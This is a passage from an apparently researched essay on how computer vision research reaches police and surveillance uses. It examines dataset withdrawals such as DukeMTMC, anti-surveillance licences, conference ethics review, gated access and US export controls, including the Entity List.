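A surveillance patent could cite any of these papers. In a hypothetical conference of 1,000 papers, 55 are about surveillance tasks, and surveillance patents cite 40 of those and 260 of the rest. Then 5.5% of the papers are about surveillance, 30% have contributed to a surveillance patent, and most of the contributing papers are about something else. Only the 5.5% is a real figure, but the example shows that the two findings can both be true of the same papers.

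The studies also rank countries differently. Acharya and colleagues found that China published the most surveillance papers, with 6,293 involving a Chinese institution against 1,894 involving an American one. Kalluri and colleagues put the United States first, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works. The most productive institutions in their study were Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT. The choice of conference and dates probably explains much of the difference. CVPR has nearly always met in the United States, and a count that starts in 1990 includes many years in which China published much less.

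On the scale from the first section, a paper on a surveillance task is grade 1 evidence at most. A patent that cites it is also grade 1, or grade 2 if a security firm owns the patent and the invention uses the paper's method. Neither study shows that a police force or an intelligence agency used any of this research.

### Was the research ever mainly civilian?

The numbers have a disagreement behind them about what the field is for. Describing civil research as drifting into surveillance is misleading if surveillance is one of the goals vision researchers set themselves, but if it is one of many uses for general methods, their research can reach the police without their having intended it.

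Good evidence supports the first view in the fields closest to policing. Acharya and colleagues checked Papers With Code, a site that tracked AI benchmarks, and review papers for each of their six tasks, and found surveillance among the stated applications every time. The most cited crowd-counting paper of 2019 called crowd counting a "hot topic", partly because of video surveillance and public security. Some of the funding also came from security sources, including army money for the Duke footage and defence money for early gait recognition.

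Birhane told Trinity College Dublin that her team found "pervasive and normalised surveillance" in vision research, contrary to the common belief that only a small part of the field is harmful. She argues that jargon such as "object", which researchers often use to include people, hides this surveillance.

The word "object" has an innocent explanation, since a detector that draws boxes around dogs, chairs and people needs one name for everything it can find. But Birhane's complaint about the word has some practical basis, because Nguyen and colleagues found that software trained only on objects can match people too.

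Strong evidence also supports the second view. General-purpose tasks such as object detection appeared in about half of the 68,400 computer vision papers that Acharya and colleagues analysed for 2019. They also describe that year's most cited re-ID paper, *Bag of Tricks and a Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-Identification*, by Chinese researchers. *Bag of Tricks* tested re-ID on Market-1501, where accuracy had risen since 2014 before levelling off at 95%. It suggested that better general methods for training neural networks had contributed most to this progress, more than anything designed for re-ID. Researchers who had never thought about street cameras therefore did much of the work that made re-ID accurate.

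Vision research has since come to rely more on shared models. *Position* examined the 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title, a word that usually means learning without human labels. The papers' use of features from models already trained by others rose steadily, and a few model families accounted for a large share of that use. FarSight, the system funded by US intelligence, also uses pretrained models, DINOv2 and CLIP. But a count of papers on surveillance tasks would probably leave out the DINOv2 paper, because it presents general-purpose image features.

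The first view fits re-ID and gait recognition, where researchers aimed from early on to recognise strangers on camera. The second fits pose estimation, object detection and the general-purpose models better. Coaching software mostly uses this second group of methods, while police search tools use both groups.

### Who pays for the conferences

*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examines conference sponsors rather than papers. Garcia and Katirai took the 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored CVPR or the field's two other main conferences between 2004 and 2024, and searched each one's website, then the wider web, then six databases of arms makers and surveillance suppliers. They found military or surveillance ties for 44% of the sponsors, with 136 (29%) counted as military and 70 (15%) as surveillance. Sponsors with both kinds of tie are counted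 only as military, so the 15% understates the share with surveillance ties. About 30% of the sponsors with either tie did not advertise it.

Military ties are the earliest in these records. CVPR had few sponsors between 2009 and 2011, but more than 78% of them had military ties. Surveillance companies hardly appeared until about 2014, when deep learning was making face recognition much more accurate. Garcia and Katirai also point out that DARPA paid for much of the early work on AI. On this account, the field had military backers before commercial money arrived.

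The sponsorship figures are weaker evidence for that history than they seem. Garcia and Katirai gave each sponsor a single label, based on evidence they gathered in 2024 and 2025. A company that sponsored CVPR in 2009 and won its first defence contract ten years later would apparently count as military from the start.

The 44% figure also has no comparison group. Large technology companies sell to nearly everyone, so we can't tell whether 44% is high without knowing how many similar companies outside computer vision have military or police customers. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that they cannot show that sponsorship caused any particular military or surveillance use, and that relying on English-language sources biases their results. This bias probably hides some Chinese companies' ties.

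Garcia and Katirai's most revealing case is AnyVision, an Israeli company later renamed Oosto. It sponsored a contest at a 2020 workshop on fair face recognition, which aimed to reduce errors linked to gender and skin colour. The contest drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision paid the €2,000 in prizes and labelled images for the dataset. Garcia and Katirai write that the company's main clients included Israeli authorities and that its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Face recognition has tended to make more mistakes with people who are not white, so a company that sells it for use on Palestinians has a commercial reason to want those errors reduced.

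Many contestants probably entered to make face recognition fairer, and they may have succeeded. Their work was still useful to AnyVision, a surveillance supplier that had helped set up the contest. Garcia and Katirai don't show that any entry went into AnyVision's product, so the contest is evidence that a security company was interested in the research, but not that a state used it.

### A surveillance paper about mice

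Some newer counts look at who wrote a paper. A report by the consultancy Strategy Risks, described in the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), found that two state-backed Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The Shanghai institute's director since 2020 is also a senior scientist at the company that built a policing system used in Xinjiang. That is a good reason to examine these partnerships, but the count includes papers on any subject.

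The report lists AlphaTracker, a system from MIT and Johns Hopkins, among its surveillance technologies and describes it as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". This seems to be a tool for tracking laboratory mice. *AlphaTracker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which has authors from both universities, presents a tool of that name that follows unmarked mice so that neuroscientists can study their behaviour. It tracks the snout, ears and base of the tail on each animal.

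Chen and colleagues adapted the tool from AlphaPose, a library for estimating human poses, so in this case the technique went from humans to animals. They also suggest that the part that groups behaviours could, with training, work on fish, marmosets and humans.

But the way AlphaTracker keeps track of identity would be of little use for following a suspect through a city. Re-ID relies on differences in appearance, and laboratory mice look alike. Chen and colleagues instead compare positions in neighbouring frames, with the score

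$$\text{Sim}=\mathrm{IOU}(B_i^{t},B_j^{t+1})+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{IOU}(P_{ik}^{t},P_{jk}^{t+1})$$

Here $B_i^t$ is the box around animal $i$ in frame $t$, and $P_{ik}^t$ is a small box around its $k$-th body point. IOU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 10 units square moves 2 units sideways between frames, the shared area is 80 and the total is 120, so the IOU is 0.67. The software treats the pair with the highest score as the same animal. This works while the camera keeps the animal in view. When a person leaves one camera's view and appears on another, there is no overlap to measure.

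The published paper lists neither of the two laboratories as an affiliation, although it does list the similarly named Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. One doubtful example doesn't discredit the whole report, which also covers research on tracking people in crowds, but it shows how easily a count grows when it includes any paper whose method somebody could conceivably use for surveillance.

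A stricter test considers both a paper's subject and its authors. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, identified nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2022 and judged that many had military or surveillance applications. To find examples relevant to public security, *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023) required a keyword such as "biometrics" or "emotion recognition" and a Chinese co-author from a policing body or an institution with close ties to one. The mouse paper would fail this test because of its subject. If a paper passes, people close to the police took part in the research, but that doesn't show that any police force used the result.

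### Counting what governments use

In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reported that at least 75 of 176 countries were actively using AI for surveillance, including 64 that used face recognition. Its index identifies the companies that supplied the technology but doesn't trace the research behind their products. It also doesn't separate lawful from unlawful uses.

To measure how often vision research ends up in surveillance, someone would have to trace it to the companies that use it and then to their government contracts. Harvey and LaPlace traced which companies used the Duke footage, and Beraja and colleagues matched Chinese face recognition firms to government contracts. Combining these methods would show what share of the companies that used a given dataset or model later sold to the police. It would not show that the research went into the products they sold, unless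 product documents or licence notices named the dataset or model.

Such a count would miss some routes altogether, because they need not involve a paper or patent. Brookings (2022), another American think tank, describes how banks and gyms that use face recognition to check one customer at a time collect higher-quality data than surveillance normally provides. A company can use the data to improve its software, which can later serve authoritarian purposes elsewhere. Acharya and colleagues note that their own count leaves out classified research and unpublished work by companies. They add that a country's ability to watch its people also depends on how many cameras it has, how well officials can combine the data, and what limits the law and public opinion impose.

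## Would different release norms have stopped it?

Different release norms would probably not have kept these tools from police forces and surveillance companies, but they would have better protected the people in the footage. Researchers can withdraw a dataset, restrict its use in a licence, share it only with approved applicants, or refuse to publish papers that rely on it. They have tried all four on footage or models like those in the earlier sections, so there is evidence of how well these measures work.

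### Withdrawing a dataset

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced how researchers used three datasets. Two were DukeMTMC, the footage of students, and MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million face pictures gathered by Microsoft researchers. Of the datasets on their list that had been withdrawn by their creators, these two were the most cited. The third was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a face recognition test from 2007. They analysed a sample of 946 papers that cited the three datasets or anything made from them. They found 41 derivatives, a term they use for both new datasets made from the originals and models trained on them.

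Duke and Microsoft both took their data down in April 2019. In a 20% sample of the papers citing DukeMTMC or its derivatives, papers from 2020 used the data 73 times, which suggests about 365 uses across all papers from that year. Of the 73 uses, 63 were of DukeMTMC-reID, a set of cropped images of pedestrians, and only one was of the original videos. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original videos anywhere, but the two most popular derivatives, which Duke did not control, were still available for download.

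A paper from 2020 may report work that began before the takedown, so the count doesn't show that hundreds of teams ignored it. That doesn't explain the dataset's use in more recent papers. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* notes that Duke retracted the dataset but still compares methods on it. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) includes it among nine test datasets, and *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) uses it as one of two. Three of the six benchmarks in *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) come from the Duke footage. Its researchers promised to withhold their data-processing code and trained models on "ethical and legal" grounds, which seems inconsistent with using the footage.

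Some researchers had a practical reason to keep using the data. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025) studies which visible traits help match people, and identifies DukeMTMC and Market-1501 as the only benchmarks with usable labels for those traits.

The creators also failed to say clearly that people should stop using the datasets. Carlo Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, while the Duke dataset's own page disappeared. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". By contrast, when Tiny Images, an image collection, was withdrawn over offensive labels and lack of consent, its creators asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Peng and colleagues found a Reddit post from a student writing a thesis on re-ID who had seen the Duke data listed as unavailable and asked if anyone had a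 copy. Another poster mentioned the privacy investigation and asked for a copy or an alternative.

Better record-keeping would help. A journal can attach a retraction notice to a paper, but none of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had a lasting identifier for a notice to refer to. In 42 of 446 citations, they couldn't tell which dataset, if any, the citing researchers had used.

### Non-commercial terms

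Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on it, and 18 of them had licences that allowed commercial use. The law is unclear on whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues quote a person in an online discussion who said nearly everyone assumes it doesn't, because it would be "extremely inconvenient" otherwise. A company that trained a model on the pictures itself would fairly clearly break the licence, but it can download a model that someone else trained and get much the same benefit with less obvious risk.

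The Duke dataset had a standard Creative Commons licence that let people copy and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes. A police force or an intelligence agency isn't a commercial user, so it could have trained its own software on the images of students without breaking the terms. The licence also required adapted versions to carry the same terms with no further restrictions, so a research group that released a cropped version with a ban on surveillance would apparently have broken the licence.

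Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence of commercial use of DukeMTMC. But they looked mainly at published research, and a company that used the footage in a product would have little reason to mention it.

### What a conference can refuse

In 2020 the ethics panel at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, recommended that no accepted paper should use DukeMTMC. NeurIPS's review of *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020) records that the issue arose when a reviewer pointed out that Duke had taken the data down a year earlier. The researchers replied that they needed it for comparison because papers at that year's CVPR conference had used it. After the panel's ruling, reviewers who had liked the paper lowered their scores.

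The senior reviewer thought it unfair to reject the paper for this alone, and accepted it on condition that the researchers remove every Duke result, state that the dataset had been taken down and should no longer be used, and reproduce their findings on other data. The organisers then checked the final version. They set the same conditions for a second re-ID paper, according to NeurIPS's review of *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020).

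So conference review can remove withdrawn data from a paper, but it barely slowed the second team, Lv, Gu and Liu. Their published paper reports results on Market-1501 and on MSMT17, a larger campus dataset. They had already reported MSMT17 results in their reply to the reviewers, which they wrote before the ethics review and which NeurIPS also published. In that reply, their best method raised rank-1 accuracy on MSMT17 from 63.4% to 68.1%, and the final paper reports the same 68.1%. Their code is public.

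The panel objected mainly to the filming. Its members wrote that the students had not consented and had little power to object to their own university. They also wanted the researchers to admit that surveillance is the usual purpose of re-ID, and one warned that the first team's method could help "malicious actors" follow people across security cameras. But none of the three conditions limited how either method could be used. Researchers can satisfy an ethics rule about data collection by finding other data, whatever their software is for.

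These were two papers at one conference. Peng and colleagues recommend that conference committees ask researchers to name their datasets, justify the choice, and confirm that they followed the terms and checked whether the datasets had been withdrawn. If every conference did this, the 2025 and 2026 uses described above would become hard to publish, but companies that never submit papers would be unaffected.

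### Leaving data out, and asking permission

Some researchers avoid withdrawn data without being told to. Abeywardena, Sumanthiran and colleagues left the Duke data out of *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) because of privacy concerns. They also left out MSMT17, which had disappeared from its original website for reasons they didn't know. They describe the resulting shortage of training data as a significant limitation. They kept Market-1501, though there is no record that anyone told the people photographed.

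A larger project did without the Duke data. *Instruct-ReID* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) combined 12 public datasets into one of nearly five million images and 328,604 identities. The team says it checked that none of the 12 had been withdrawn, though MSMT17 is among them. Anyone who wants the team's labels must sign an agreement to use them only for non-commercial research and not for "unlawful, unethical, or malicious purposes". Some of the team worked at SenseTime, the Chinese company that had co-written one of the Duke papers in 2018. By leaving out the Duke data, they followed the norm on withdrawn data, and their model still beat the previous best on all three of the standard re-ID benchmarks they tested.

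Researchers can also ask for permission. *Adversarial Pairwise Reverse Attention for Camera Performance Imbalance in Person Re-Identification* (Ang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team in Singapore built NTU-Outdoor-38, a dataset showing 549 people on 38 cameras. The team wrote a phone app that recorded each volunteer's consent, a reference picture, a description of their appearance and their location during the filming, which shortened the search for them in the video. The team labelled only people who had signed up and discarded pictures of everyone else.

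This answers the complaint about the Duke students almost completely, but it does nothing to keep the research away from the state. Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency supported the work. The cameras were real surveillance cameras on lamp-posts, chosen because other datasets have unrealistic viewing angles. A standard re-ID method averaged 74.0 mAP per camera on the Duke data and 33.3 on this set, so the volunteers gave researchers a harder and more realistic test for street surveillance. (Ang and colleagues also tested on the Duke data, three years after its withdrawal.)

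### If the Duke footage had been gated

Gated access means people must apply for the data and accept conditions. It was a plausible alternative for DukeMTMC, because the university's ethics board had approved a study that would share data with outside researchers only on request. Suppose the team had done this in 2016 and also banned applicants from passing on the data or publishing derivatives.

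The students would have benefited considerably. Nobody could have legitimately published DukeMTMC-reID, so most of the uses that Peng and colleagues counted would have needed separate applications. Cheng and colleagues would have needed Duke's permission to include 1,690 of the people recorded there in their surveillance face dataset. But without the Duke images, that dataset would have lost only about 11% of its people and 4% of its faces, since the rest came from 16 other sources.

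Access restrictions can also fail to stop a dataset from spreading. Microsoft had banned redistribution of MS-Celeb-1M, but people still shared it through a file-sharing site after the takedown. Restrictions may also let in the companies that worry people. Access to Gait3D, the supermarket dataset, is strictly controlled case by case, yet the competition team that trained on it came from Fujitsu, which sells software for detecting suspicious behaviour.

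Re-ID researchers had other data, so they would have lost less than the students would have gained. The sizes below come from Ang and colleagues and from He and colleagues. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) describes several of the sources.

| Dataset | Year | People | Images | Source of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 2015 | 1,501 | 32,668 | Campus, 6 cameras |
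| DukeMTMC-reID | 2017 | 1,812 | 36,411 | Campus, 8 cameras |
| MSMT17 | 2018 | 4,101 | 126,441 | Campus, 15 cameras |
| LaST (training part) | 2021 | 5,000 | 71,248 | About 2,000 films |
| NTU-Outdoor-38 | 2022 | 549 | 48,347 | 38 street-style cameras, volunteers |
| MALS | 2023 | 1,510,330 | 1,510,330 | Computer-generated figures, one picture each |

Market-1501 was already available when Duke released its footage, and MSMT17 came out a year after DukeMTMC-reID with more than twice as many people. Restricting access to Duke's data would therefore have caused little or no delay for most work on matching pictures of people. A team that needed two large datasets might have waited about a year.

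But cropped pictures cannot replace synchronised recordings for tracking people across cameras in continuous video. Ristani and colleagues needed five people and a year to label theirs. A company with no labelled video of its own might have lost one or two years, though this is a rough guess. Few researchers depended on the recordings. Peng and colleagues documented 14 uses of the original dataset, compared with 142 of DukeMTMC-reID.

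The substitutes had the same fault, which weakens this argument. Market-1501 and MSMT17 also show people on a campus, and Ang and colleagues list no privacy agreement for either. If gating had been the rule from 2015, academics would have had to apply for each dataset or wait several years for ones made from films, volunteers or computer-generated figures. That could have slowed open re-ID research noticeably. It would have slowed surveillance companies much less if their customers could supply footage, and might have given those companies an advantage over universities. Gating would also not have covered models that learn to match people from pictures of objects.

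Gated access also needs continued oversight, since the risk can change after release. The best reported accuracy on LFW was 84.5% in 2010, when software wasn't good enough for many real uses, and had reached 99.9% by 2021. Only 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of 49 after 2016. The disclaimer against using it to judge commercial products appeared in 2019, twelve years after release. Peng and colleagues want creators to keep reviewing how people use their data and to update the terms. Dataset creators told them that making datasets is already undervalued, and that a duty to supervise them for years might discourage people from making them.

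### If OpenPose had been gated

Restricting access to a pose model would have achieved even less. If the OpenPose code had been released only to approved sports and medical users, another team could still have rebuilt it from the published 2016 paper and the public COCO images. That would probably have taken a skilled group months rather than years.

Many users wouldn't have had to rebuild anything, because alternatives already existed. Singh and colleagues built their own pose network for their violence-detecting drone, but an existing Oxford network was nearly as accurate in their tests. AlphaPose, the library behind the mouse tracker, was another option.

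OpenPose's creators would have had to keep the method itself secret to delay security users by more than a few months, and other groups were working on the same problem. Secrecy would have harmed physiotherapists and coaches, and it would not have stopped any documented police system, because none is known to contain OpenPose.

### Licences that forbid surveillance

Restricting access to a model fails when users can easily find a substitute. General-purpose vision models are harder to replace because few organisations can afford to train them, so the terms their makers set might matter more.

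Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use a model but forbid certain uses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives surveillance as an example of a use they can forbid. Such a ban would close the gap in the Duke terms, because it can bind a police force as well as a company.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, about 12% had one restricting how the model could be used, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source terms. The best-known restricted models they list generate text or images. Other major developers, including Mistral and Alibaba, publish model families without such restrictions. McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where people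 could build a licence from a menu of clauses. Users made 308 licences in 14 months, mostly choosing clauses against deception, law-breaking and malware.

There is good evidence that developers drop licence terms when they reuse a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into more than 136,000 code repositories and compared each model's licence with the repository's. They judged that 35.5% of these model-to-repository links broke the model's licence. Of the repositories that used a model with AI-specific terms, which usually include limits on use, 0.4% kept that kind of licence. Of those that used a non-commercial model, 6.7% kept a non-commercial licence. Most switched to a permissive licence, which allows almost anything.

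The 35.5% figure depends on how one reads the AI-specific licences. A European Commission compatibility table, which doesn't cover those licences properly, flags only 3.2% of the same links. The study compares licences, so it doesn't show whether anyone later did what the original terms forbade. A developer who replaces a licence that bans surveillance with one that doesn't has removed a warning for the next user, but that user may have no interest in surveillance.

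The follow-up by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues covers licences with few requirements, mainly keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. Even so, 95.8% of the models under these licences lacked the full licence text. Among applications built on models that did have the right documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. This matters for tracing surveillance software as well as for preventing it. A licence notice inside a security product would be grade 2 evidence that the company had used a particular model, but so few developers keep the notices that an investigator can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

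Developers also don't seem to fear being caught breaking a licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, found that licences tend to become looser as people adapt each other's models, and concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs the threat of legal action. Jewitt and colleagues point out that courts have treated open-source conditions as enforceable, so a model's owner could probably sue, but the owner would first have to find out about the breach. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". A code scanner may detect a restricted model in a program without revealing what the program is for, and a police force's internal system is unlikely to be in a public repository where it could be scanned.

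Supporters of free software also object to a ban on surveillance in principle, because they think anyone should be able to run a program for any purpose. A ban would need careful wording, because shops that count visitors and hospitals that watch for falls analyse video of people too, and it would have to distinguish these uses from surveillance.

A ban would work best against users who work openly and name their components, as the developers of FarSight, a recognition system built for American intelligence research, did. Their paper names DINOv2 and CLIP, so Meta or OpenAI could have learned of a breach by reading it. If all the makers of such models had forbidden surveillance and FarSight's developers had obeyed, they would have had to go back to recognising gait from silhouettes, which works less well when people change their clothes. A ban by Meta on DINOv2 alone would have had much less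 effect, because CLIP can support gait recognition too.

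## Would screening users and buyers have stopped it?

Checking who users, buyers and research partners were before giving them access would probably have stopped very little. The security companies known to have used the Duke footage were not yet on the main American list when they used it, and most of the police forces known to use these tools got them from suppliers in their own country.

A university can check who downloads its data and who its staff write papers with. A company can check its customers, and a government can require a licence for sales abroad. All of them need a way to decide whom to refuse, usually a list of names. In the United States the main list is the Entity List, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main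 American export rules.

### Checking who downloaded the Duke footage

Harvey's list of users in *Duke MTMC Dataset* makes a good test because it gives names and years. Thirteen entries are organisations in China. Suppose Duke had made everyone apply for the footage and checked each applicant against the Entity List as it stood at the time.

| Organisation | Entries | Years | Joined the Entity List | Match at the time? |
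|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | 2 | 2018 | May 2001 | Yes |
| National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | 2 | 2018 | February 2015 | Yes |
| Army Engineering University | 1 | 2019 | Not under its own name by March 2020 | Probably not |
| Megvii | 3 | 2017–2018 | October 2019 | No |
| Hikvision | 1 | 2018 | October 2019 | No |
| SenseTime | 2, one with SenseNets | 2018 | October 2019 | No |
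| SenseNets | The joint entry with SenseTime | 2018 | June 2020 | No |
| CloudWalk | 2 | 2018–2019 | June 2020 | No |

The check would have matched four of the 13 entries, or five if the Army Engineering University was on the list under another name. It would have missed all five companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Hikvision, Megvii and SenseTime on 9 October 2019, more than five months after Duke closed the dataset's website. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added CloudWalk and SenseNets on 5 June 2020.

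Screening would have flagged the two universities more or less by accident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2020), a copy of the full list, dates Beihang's entry to almost 13 years before anyone filmed the students. NUDT's entry has nothing to do with cameras. According to the bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors to build two supercomputers that the US government believed were used in nuclear explosive activities.

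Newspapers would have been only slightly quicker than the government, since the New York Times reported on four of these companies in the same month that Duke closed the website.

It would have been more useful for Duke to ask applicants whether they sold cameras or recognition software to the police. Hikvision and Megvii could not easily have denied it. But the question would also have caught Vision Semantics, the British company that Harvey links to the UK Ministry of Defence, and it is hard to see how Duke could have refused companies for selling to the police while accepting work supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The dataset's creators had security uses in mind from the start, so a rule against surveillance users would have excluded the people the dataset was for. A rule against surveillance users from only some countries would have been easier to apply, but Duke would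 then have been choosing between governments.

### What the Entity List restricts

A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

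The October 2019 decision added 28 organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the region's police college, and eight were companies, including Dahua, the camera maker that reported gait recognition results on CASIA-B. The committee added all 28 for their part in China's repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. By July 2024 the bureau had listed 103 organisations on human rights grounds. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 decision names Watrix, the gait recognition company.

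For the companies in the table, the licence requirement applies to every item under the EAR and to any deal in which the company is the buyer, a go-between or the final user. The bureau presumes it will refuse applications, except in a few categories such as medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. This limits what Hikvision can get from American suppliers but does not stop it from selling cameras to a police force in Xinjiang or anywhere else.

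It also doesn't cover most published research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the EAR, with some exceptions, once the public can get them and pass them on without restriction. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a US physics laboratory, says that posting on an open website is enough, and includes computer-readable datasets among the things a researcher might submit for publication. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* concludes that the rules exempt most open-source software. A separate clause, the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

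American export law probably didn't require Duke to refuse any of the 13 users, even the four whose entries matched the list, because Duke had put its footage on a public website. The law probably doesn't require the makers of CLIP or DINOv2 to refuse a listed company today either, since they put the models online for anyone to download.

If Duke had shared the footage only with approved applicants and banned them from passing it on, it could no longer have relied on the exemption for publicly available material, though the exemption for fundamental research might still have applied. Restricting access could therefore have made screening a legal duty instead of a voluntary check. Before October 2019, that duty would have covered Beihang and NUDT but none of the companies.

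Some evidence suggests that listing an organisation doesn't end the work the listing is aimed at. NUDT was added to the list in February 2015 because of its supercomputers. More than four years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) still described it as one of three organisations leading China's development of next-generation supercomputers. In 2023, four years after SenseTime was listed, its staff helped to build Instruct-ReID, the large re-identification dataset and model. They used public datasets, which they could still get despite the listing.

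Restricted access to American chips may have held both organisations back. But NUDT could still apply for the chips, and the bureau had promised to consider its applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal. A re-ID model also needs much less computing power than a nuclear simulation, so a listing hinders work on supercomputers more than work on person search.

### Checking research partners

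A research partner gets more than someone who only downloads the code, including access before its release and help from people who know how to fix it. Harvey's list includes two partnerships that show what screening might have found.

In 2018 researchers from University College London and NUDT published a joint paper on detecting many objects in surveillance video, using the Duke footage. NUDT had been on the American list for three years, so anyone in London who checked would have found it. But the list governs exports of items under American rules and does not forbid a British academic from writing a paper with a listed university, so the paper could still have gone ahead.

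The other paper, also from 2018, is the re-ID paper that Harvey lists under CloudWalk and again under IARPA and IBM. Checking the Entity List would not have flagged CloudWalk, which was added two years later. Even IARPA, an American intelligence agency, could be connected to a paper with CloudWalk, so a university's export office would probably not have done better.

Listings have prompted universities to review existing partnerships, but by then a partner would already have had whatever the project had produced. The export-control trade journal WorldECR (2019) relays a Bloomberg report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime because of the October listing. Days after that listing, the law firm Hogan Lovells advised in *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) that universities doing research with the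 28 organisations, and companies trading with them, needed to consider the restrictions carefully.

A university can also draw up its own list, with more names than the law requires. Of the first 17 names on the University of Central Florida's *List of High Risk Entities* (2020), 16 are Chinese military bodies, mostly army and air force academies. Such a list is better suited than the Entity List to screening out the Army Engineering University. It is less clear that such a list would help with a company like Megvii, whose research looks like any other vision laboratory's.

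### Checking police buyers abroad

Products are easier to screen than papers because the seller knows who is paying and often has to install or maintain the software. American rules already make some use of this. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security notice on military customers, exporters need a licence to send items to the armed forces or national police of China, Russia or Venezuela, but only if the items are on a set list.

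In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed adding facial recognition systems to the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods and software that may need a licence. It also proposed a new class of customer, the "foreign-security end user", meaning any body with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force". The class would include ministries and city police, private firms that do such work for them, prisons, and forensic laboratories. An exporter would need a licence to sell these customers anything on the control list if they were in a country under an American arms embargo or one that the United States treats as a sponsor of terrorism.

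Suppose an American company wants to sell person-search software to a city police force in one of those countries. The force is clearly a foreign-security end user, so whether the company needs a licence depends on whether the software is on the control list. The proposed software entry covers matching voices, fingerprints and facial features, and explicitly excludes software that only detects people or objects. Re-ID does more than detect people, but it matches build and clothing, so the entry doesn't cover it. The entry doesn't cover gait recognition either. Unless another entry applied, the company could sell both without a licence.

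The bureau could still tell the company in writing that this particular sale needed a licence, or put the police force on the Entity List. Either step would depend on the bureau hearing about the sale or the force in time.

If the same software also searched by face, as BriefCam's can, the company would need a licence, but it could avoid that by selling only the body search. Restrictions on face recognition created a market for Track in the United States, and an export rule about faces could create one abroad.

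Exporters had warned of a similar problem. When the bureau asked for views in 2020, it received 22 comments, and in 11 of them the commenters preferred controls on customers and uses to controls on listed items. They argued that the items have too many ordinary uses and that a list goes out of date as the technology changes. The proposal illustrates the second problem, because FarSight's developers were already combining face, body and gait when the bureau wrote an entry that named only one of the three.

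The comments also included a reasonable case against any control. Carmakers were working on face recognition that lets a driver in without a key, and airports use it for safety. The bureau responded by exempting software that only checks whether someone may open a phone, car or building. It expected fewer than 200 licence applications from the whole proposal, so the burden on exporters would have been small, and perhaps the effect would have been too.

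The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended the comment period to 15 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule by February 2026.

The Noldus case is a harder test for screening, because the sale came years before the relevant US listings. The Dutch company supplied behaviour analysis software to Shihezi University in Xinjiang in 2012. The university comes under the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. In 2019, the United States listed the Corps's police bureau and Shihezi's city police, but not the university. Checking the university's name would therefore have found no match in 2012 or against the 2019 listings. The American rules also would not have applied to a Dutch product without some American link, such as American components. Asking about the university's purpose might have worked better.

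### Names, nationality and wrong refusals

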